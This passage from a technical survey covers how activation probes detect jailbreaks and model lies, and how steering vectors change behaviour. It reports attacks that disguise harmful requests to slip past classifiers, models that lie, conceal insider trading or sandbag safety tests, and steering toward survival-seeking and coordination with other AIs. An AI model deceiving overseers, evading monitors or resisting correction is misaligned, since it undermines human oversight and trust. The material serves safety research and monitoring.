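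The probes did much worse against disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks to hide their purpose, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

### Stopping a reply partway through

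Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written list of rules about what they should block. The 2026 version protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks the reply as well as the prompt, because attackers had learned to scatter a request across harmless-looking text or to ask for an answer in coded language. A coded reply may look harmless unless the classifier also checks the question.

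The system has to stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it, so its probe must score every token. The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns into instructions for a weapon and the other into a school chemistry lesson. Ordinary training would apply each exchange's label to all of its tokens, which would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50% even though that text is harmless.

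Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by changing the loss. They average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, and weight each position by how harmful the probe considers it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\ell$ is the usual logistic-regression loss.

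An exchange might have only two positions, with the opening scoring −4 and the continuation scoring 3. If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a loss of 2.03, nearly all of it from the opening. The new weights give 0.05, because the opening gets less than a thousandth of the total weight. If the exchange is harmless, the new weights raise the loss from 1.53 to 3.05, because the score of 3 is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate reply. In tests on earlier jailbreaks, the weighting and the averaging each helped, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped.

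The finished system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Keeping the probe's score makes sense because the probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's errors than another text classifier's errors did.

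Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of real queries. Anthropic also paid people to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. The table compares the system with three earlier designs.

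| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

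The final system clearly uses much less computation, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal attack, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. At the vulnerability rate of the cascade of two language models, the expected number in that many attempts would be 1.7, and testers would find one or none about half the time by chance. Even at the old system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The lack of a universal attack is also limited evidence of security, because the testers had found none against the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the paid programme did.

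Anthropic now uses the same arrangement against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained language model. Whether an exchange is blocked depends on both the probe's and the language model's verdicts. On most interfaces, a less capable model then answers blocked requests. In a test that required building working exploits for known browser flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. The tasks were not disguised, so the result shows little about how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

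Fable 5's filter also deliberately blocks many harmless requests to avoid missing dangerous ones. Anthropic calls these requests, which it would prefer to allow, a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to reduce false positives cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that most of the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

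### Do the probes detect harm or just familiar wording?

McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about leaving through the emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes. It could also fail to flag a plea for "responsible money laundering".

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such errors are typical. They trained probes to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same two sets, but they often failed almost completely on other sets of harmful requests. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught 0.5% of the requests in one unfamiliar set and 0.4% in another. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original two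 sets, mostly above 95%, so high accuracy there didn't require any understanding of harm.

The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged about 80% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the false alarms almost disappeared. The probes had apparently learned how the requests were phrased. When asked directly, the language models themselves classified at least 96% of requests correctly.

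These are harsh tests of narrowly trained probes. Each probe was trained on at most 500 examples from a single source of harmful text, whereas McKenzie and colleagues tried to vary their training data. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank unfamiliar requests fairly well and still misclassify nearly all of them at a threshold that suited the old data.

A larger test supports a milder version of their conclusion. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. With the usual random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin trained the probe on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the other, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

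Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well on the random split just by recognising where a prompt came from. This was easy, since another classifier identified the source dataset from sparse autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy. To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full probe with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

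$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is 0.125, and the feature was mostly useful for that dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts. But they may not be the main cause of the drop. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, say the earlier work found that these shortcuts did not causally explain the drop, and several standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training source failed to close the gap.

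Probes that monitor a reply as it is generated are also prone to relying on keywords because both the maximum and Anthropic's weighted loss let a few high scores decide the outcome. A biologist who mentions a dangerous pathogen can therefore set off an alarm. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and penalised uneven scores in harmless exchanges. On biology conversations, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% compared with strong existing probes.

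The new rule requires less agreement than it seems to. The windows are 16 tokens long and start one token apart, so all eight can fit within 23 consecutive tokens, about the length of a sentence. He and colleagues acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms. They also didn't test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to avoid it.

Another approach, prompted probing, adds an instruction to classify the user's message, because models often recognise harm when asked. Tillman and Mossing tried it on GPT-4o, and David and Fomin then tested it on three open models, with whole datasets held out of training. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B, whose plain probe already scored near the maximum. The gains were largest where the plain probe was weak.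 On one set of harmful requests, Llama's score rose from 81 to 91.

The instruction didn't need to mention harm. Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, improved the AUROC about as much as asking whether the message was malicious. An unrelated fact about the ocean didn't help on Llama. Naming the real categories added a further benefit only at strict thresholds, which a busy service would need. The operator can add the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's working state and then discard the copy, so the reply to the user doesn't change and the model doesn't have to process the conversation twice.

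## Can a probe tell when a model is lying?

A person can usually label a harmful request by reading it, but lies are harder to label because a model can write the same false sentence for different reasons. If a chatbot writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have the fact wrong. Or it may answer "Canberra" whenever someone asks plainly, and write "Sydney" here because it is playing a bad student in a story or because someone told it to fool the user.

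A model can make a false statement, represent it as false, and intend to mislead somebody with it, but these don't always go together. A model asked to play a bad student gives a false answer, and may well represent it as false, but misleads nobody. A true remark can mislead by leaving out the important part. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and notes that everyday usage also requires an intention to deceive.

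### Probes for true and false statements

Early probes predicted only whether statements were true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to do this from a language model's activations. Their paper is titled *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but the labels didn't record whether the model had lied. They recorded whether statements were true of the world, such as a statement about where a city is.

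Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. They wrote each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. From each activation they subtracted the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the probe couldn't just detect the word "Yes". They then chose the probe's weights to minimise

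$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^{+} - (1-p_i^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p_i^{+},\,p_i^{-})^2\Big]$$

where $p_i^{+}$ and $p_i^{-}$ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$ are true. The first term penalises inconsistency. Without the second term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and have a perfect loss of 0. With it, that probe has a loss of 0.25 per question, while one that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

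A probe that outputs 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". More seriously, Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that any property that holds for exactly one version of each question can satisfy the loss. If a prompt mentions someone's opinion, for example, the probe might learn which answer that person would give.

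Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to labels in *The Geometry of Truth*, but with simpler data consisting of short, unambiguous statements about subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. A difference-of-means probe trained on one subject could transfer to some of the others, which suggests that it had learned something more general than that subject, though this may not be truth. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) list negation, writing style and the probability of the text among the features that probes for truth or deception have detected by mistake.

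### Does a truth probe read beliefs?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) makes the best-known objection. It tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on negated versions of the statements they were trained on, and the probes often got them wrong. If a probe detects what the model believes and labels "Paris is in France" as true, it should label "Paris is not in France" as false.

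They also had a conceptual objection, which better accuracy wouldn't answer. On any list of simple facts, many properties coincide with truth, such as being something most people would say. A probe could learn one of these properties instead of truth and still score perfectly.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a language model can't know or believe anything because it is trained only to predict text. Tracking the truth may help a model predict text, just as it helped humans survive and have children. They propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A probe's accuracy on a list of facts is relevant only to the first condition.

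One reply to the objection is to fix the training data. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of two directions. One follows truth in general, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions. This deals with negation, but researchers first had to identify negation as the problem.

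### Training on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe to detect deception rather than false statements. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example starts with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then insert a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's reply, using the same statement with both instructions. They leave out the last five tokens, so the text stops before it becomes true or false. They train a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

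The training labels therefore record an instruction, and the model didn't write any of the replies. The test data are closer to real deception and include role-played situations with a motive to deceive, a simulated trader that conceals its use of inside information, and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in the role-play test. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its tokens' scores, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the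 AUROC.

The method also did much worse on some other datasets. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, when the model was explicitly told to convince the user of something false, down to 0.374, when the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. The probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe reacted to a spokesperson failing to protect the company.

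Researchers trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices matter. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. The best single wording raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the wordings after seeing the results. In a fairer test on 16 kinds of deception, probes with instructions describing the specific kind beat the standard probe on 12.

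Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. Their evidence fits a simpler explanation, which is that the probes detect the instruction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when the model has a reason to lie:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

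where $d$ is the share of replies in which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies in 10% of replies when told to be honest and 70% when told to deceive, the agreement is 80%. A perfect detector of the instruction would then be wrong about lying one time in five. Jayabahu also inserted replies that made no claim which could be true or false, and probes could still tell which instruction the model had received.

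### Seven kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on lies that the models wrote themselves. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The labels therefore depend on what the model represents as false, though how this is applied varies by dataset. In one, the model is told to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). In another, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, such as one about biological weapons, after giving the right answer elsewhere.

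*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) retested four of the datasets with different training data and more types of probe. The table shows AUROCs from both studies. The Llama figures are for the benchmark's own probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The Mistral figures are for logistic regressions trained on examples of deception from outside the benchmark, except in the last column, where the probe was trained on half of the dataset in question. That probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its reply had been deceptive.

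| Kind of lie | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B, early layer | Mistral, later layer | Mistral, trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Getting facts wrong when told to deceive | 0.95 | – | – | – |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
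| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain a signal that separates lies from honest replies, but probes trained on other kinds of lie don't detect it. More complicated probes and sparse autoencoder features did little better. Moustafa and colleagues also compared training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Training on omissions worked best for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge at both depths, but no type was best in every case, and mixing all three was never best. They didn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

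Moustafa and colleagues think the AUROC is 0.12 because the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. Al Zami and colleagues' results make this doubtful. They trained a probe with the benchmark's recipe at two layers of Llama, and its AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 but 0.936 at layer 40. The wording of the replies probably matters more. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies claim knowledge. A detector that only checks whether the reply's text says "I don't know" reaches an AUROC of 0.916.

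The probe at layer 40 caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. Its AUROC was still high because it scored the lies above most honest replies to hazardous questions.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. If the answer key is faulty, a model that contradicts it may not be lying.

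They raise a similar doubt about models that researchers have fine-tuned to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state a belief in their written reasoning and then contradict it in their replies. One of them writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentence into French, but when asked about her gender, it says it has no idea.

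For these models, a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.85 on lies caused by a prompt, but 0.52 on lies instilled by training. A new probe, which reads the activation when the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

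### When two labels always agree

Jayabahu shows that the training data can produce a score far below 0.5, so such a score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth. In his experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value.

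Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly. The true bit then always equals the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels for "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical, and the data can't show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $t$ be the true bit and $a$ the prescribed answer, each written as +1 or −1, and suppose that the activations contain both. Two probes might have the scores

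$$s_1 = 0.8\,t + 0.2\,a, \qquad s_2 = 0.2\,t + 0.8\,a$$

With allies, $a = t$, so both scores equal $t$ and both probes are perfect. With rivals, $a = -t$, so $s_1 = 0.6\,t$ and $s_2 = -0.6\,t$. The first probe is still always right, but the second is always wrong unless its sign is reversed. Testing on new conversations with allies can't distinguish the probes. Neither can a control task with random labels, since both probes read information that is really in the activations. Because $a = -t$ with rivals, a probe trained on allies that has an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth in conversations with rivals has an AUROC of exactly 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

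Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a weighted sum of the activations could still recover the truth. The second group of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

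Retraining a probe for each new situation can also be misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model. For one wording, a newly trained probe and a probe kept from another wording were both perfectly accurate with allies. With rivals, the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the older probe's was 0.986. Someone who saw only the new probe's results might conclude that the wording had made the model hide the truth.

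The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance through layer 16 and perfectly by layer 24, which suggests it was reading a result the model had computed. But the models in this version lied only some of the time. Jayabahu doesn't show that aliasing caused the low scores in other studies. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have before catching a model in a lie.

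### Limiting the directions a probe can use

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make probes transfer better without examples of the lies they will have to detect. Both are based on the assumption that an ordinary probe is too flexible. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so the probe can combine general signs of deception with quirks of its training data. Both methods therefore limit the probe to a few directions, which they choose in different ways.

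In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) got their directions by having a model answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and its normal self. They averaged the activations for each character to get one vector apiece. Subtracting the average honest vector from the average deceptive one gives a direction that can serve as a lie detector without further training. Alternatively, principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the characters differ most, and a probe is then trained on each reply's positions along the top three.

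On small Llama models, this improved most results when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Some results got worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

Al Zami and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained ordinary probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others, which gave an average AUROC of 0.732. Probes using the three persona numbers scored lower, at 0.639, but the simple difference between deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832. Adding ten roles, including some that falsely deny knowing things, raised this to 0.916. The particular roles may not explain the improvement, because adding random roles to random sets of characters produced as large a gain about one time in six. The expanded direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral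 and Gemma models, but on Qwen2.5 72B it scored 0.453 and ordinary probes scored 0.559.

The persona direction's ability to detect lies seems to depend heavily on wording. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", including both lies and honest replies, the expanded direction had an AUROC of 0.721 on Llama. The best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733. Even on the full datasets, the expanded direction caught only 47% of lies with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies.

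They then built a direction that wording couldn't influence in the same way. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, higher than nearly all random directions. It only narrowly did so for Qwen and failed to for Gemma, which had just 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions.

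In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) took their directions from the probe's own training data. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play dataset and found the 100 directions along which its activations varied most. For each direction, they prompted a language model with the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring replies to describe the difference and rate how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. The final probe used the 19 directions with the top rating.

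They also picked directions using labelled examples from the test setting to see how much better the choice could have been. A developer wouldn't normally have those examples.

| Test setting | All directions | Chosen by a language model | Chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The right-hand column shows that a probe trained only on role-play can detect sandbagging fairly well if somebody picks the right directions. The language model mostly failed to find them. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help either, because those directions failed to transfer.

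Persona coordinates had a harder test than Yoo and Skapars's probe. They were tested on four models from different developers and failed on one. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset. They reported only AUROC, so nobody knows how many lies their probe would catch at a low false positive rate.

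## How does adding a vector to activations change behaviour?

A probe can flag a lie, but it doesn't stop the model from writing one. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs, so that the model writes something different. The basic operation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $h$ is (1, 2), $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the strength is 2, the new activation is (2.2, 3.6).

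The projection of an activation on $v$ measures how far the activation lies along $v$. Steering raises the projection from 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 to 2.2 × 0.6 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 4.2. The increase equals the steering strength because $v$ has length 1. The projection on (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to $v$, stays at −0.4.

The effect on the output is easiest to calculate at the last layer. If we ignore a rescaling step that most models include, the score of token $k$ is a weighted sum $w_k \cdot h$, so adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w_k \cdot v$. If this raises the score of "great" by 1 more than the score of "awful", the softmax function multiplies the odds of "great" over "awful" by about 2.7, whatever the text.

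Steering at an earlier layer is less predictable because the changed activations alter what every later layer adds to the stream, and attention carries the change to later tokens. The steering vector can therefore change the subject or tone of a whole passage instead of just making a few words more likely, but nobody can work out its effect from the vector alone.

### Finding the vector

Engineers usually start with pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ended one copy of each question with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, and the other copy with the letter of the opposite answer. They then recorded the activation at the letter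 in both copies and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big)$$

Averaging reduces differences that have nothing to do with the behaviour, such as the answer's letter. Suppose the behaviour contributes (0.6, 0.8) to every difference in activations, and ending with "A" rather than "B" contributes (1, 0). A question whose positive answer is A gives (1.6, 0.8), one whose positive answer is B gives (−0.4, 0.8), and their average is (0.6, 0.8). If the positive answer were always A, the vector would be (1.6, 0.8), and adding it would also make the model more likely to answer A.

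### Choosing a layer, tokens and a strength

No theory predicts the best layer for adding a vector, so engineers try several. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and measured the effect on 50 questions that they hadn't used to make the vectors. The best layer was about 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. A vector from layer 13 of the smaller model also worked at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model may have already used the relevant information by that layer.

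The engineer also has to choose which tokens to steer. Some methods change only a few tokens of the prompt, and others change every token of the reply. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the user's prompt. They point out that steering every token limits how strong the steering can be before the text deteriorates, and that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might work better.

A steering strength that is too low does nothing, and one that is too high produces bad text. The effect of a given strength also depends on the length of the activation. Adding a vector of length 2 is a large change to the activation (1, 2), which has a length of about 2.2, but a tiny one to an activation of length 200. The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, so the same vector has less effect in later layers. For this reason, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues,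 2026) scales its steering vectors to the average length of the stream at the chosen layer.

Steering has so many settings that some combination may look good by luck. To guard against this, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the vector, layer, token position and strength before the final test. It also compares the vector with random vectors of the same length, since adding any large enough vector will change what a model writes. Even with good settings, the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

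### From gradients to fixed vectors

Early methods calculated a new change for every token. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined GPT-2 with a small classifier for an attribute such as positive sentiment, or with a plain list of words about a topic. Before choosing each token, their program found the small change to the stored activations of the earlier text that would most increase the probability of the attribute. Leaving out a scaling factor, each step was

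$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)$$

where $H$ stands for the stored activations, $\Delta H$ for the total change so far and $a$ for the attribute. The program took 3 to 10 such steps per token. Following the classifier alone would soon have produced nonsense, so another term kept the predictions close to those of unmodified GPT-2.

Human judges found 46.9% of the steered passages to be on topic, compared with 11.1% without steering. Generating several unsteered passages and keeping the best one raised the share to only 15.8%. Steering reduced fluency slightly, from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Its main drawback was the extra computation at every token.

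Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Inference-Time Intervention* by computing fixed vectors in advance. The attention part of each layer has several heads, and each head adds its own vector to the stream. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers. They then shifted the outputs of only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, moving each output a set number of standard deviations along that head's "truthful" direction.

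One test of steering used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For Vicuna, a similar model, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score implies that informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Prompting did better than steering when each method could use only 5% of the questions. Putting example answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for both together.

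Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the direction. Steering along the probes' weights raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. This fits Yao and colleagues' argument that the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing it.

Inference-time intervention still needed dozens of labelled examples. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough. Its method, activation addition, subtracts the activations of a prompt like "Hate" from those of "Love" and adds the difference to the activations at a few tokens of the user's prompt. With this vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." With a vector for weddings added at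 the best layer, over 90% of its continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the method lowered the average toxicity score of the model OPT only modestly, from 0.134 to 0.112, and made its text less fluent.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treated reading and changing activations as parts of one field. They often found a direction by applying principal component analysis to the differences between paired activations. The analysis doesn't determine which end of an honesty direction means "honest", so identifying it takes a few labelled examples.

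Zou and colleagues also point out that a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same way for every input. As an alternative, they ran the model on each input with two contrasting prompts and used the difference between the resulting activations as the vector for that input. This worked much better but took more computation, so they also trained small additions to the model's parameters to imitate the effect.

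For contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues went back to fixed vectors but averaged each one over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair. The table lists the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
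| Accepting correction or changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flattery | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven behaviours increased when their vector was added and decreased when it was subtracted, but adding the flattery vector slightly reduced flattery. The vectors also had an effect when combined with instructions. Prompting the model to accept changes raised the probability of it doing so from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

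Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did little damage to general knowledge. On a two-option test, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would give 0.5, so the worst vector, at 0.57, removed nearly half of the model's advantage.

The average difference is still a common way to make steering vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the main methods and uses this one because it is simple and well supported.

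### Removing a direction or setting a feature

Subtracting a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, but removing a property altogether requires subtracting however much of that property each activation contains, as amnesic probing does.

Suppose $v$ is a sentiment direction of length 1, and the activations for a glowing film review and a scathing one have projections onto $v$ of 4 and −4. Subtracting $2v$ changes these to 2 and −6, so the later layers receive a more negative signal for both reviews. Removing the direction sets both projections to 0, so the later layers can't distinguish the reviews along it. Zou and colleagues describe a third operation, which adds $v$ when the projection is positive and subtracts it when the projection is negative. The projections become 5 and −5, which amplifies the existing sentiment signal.

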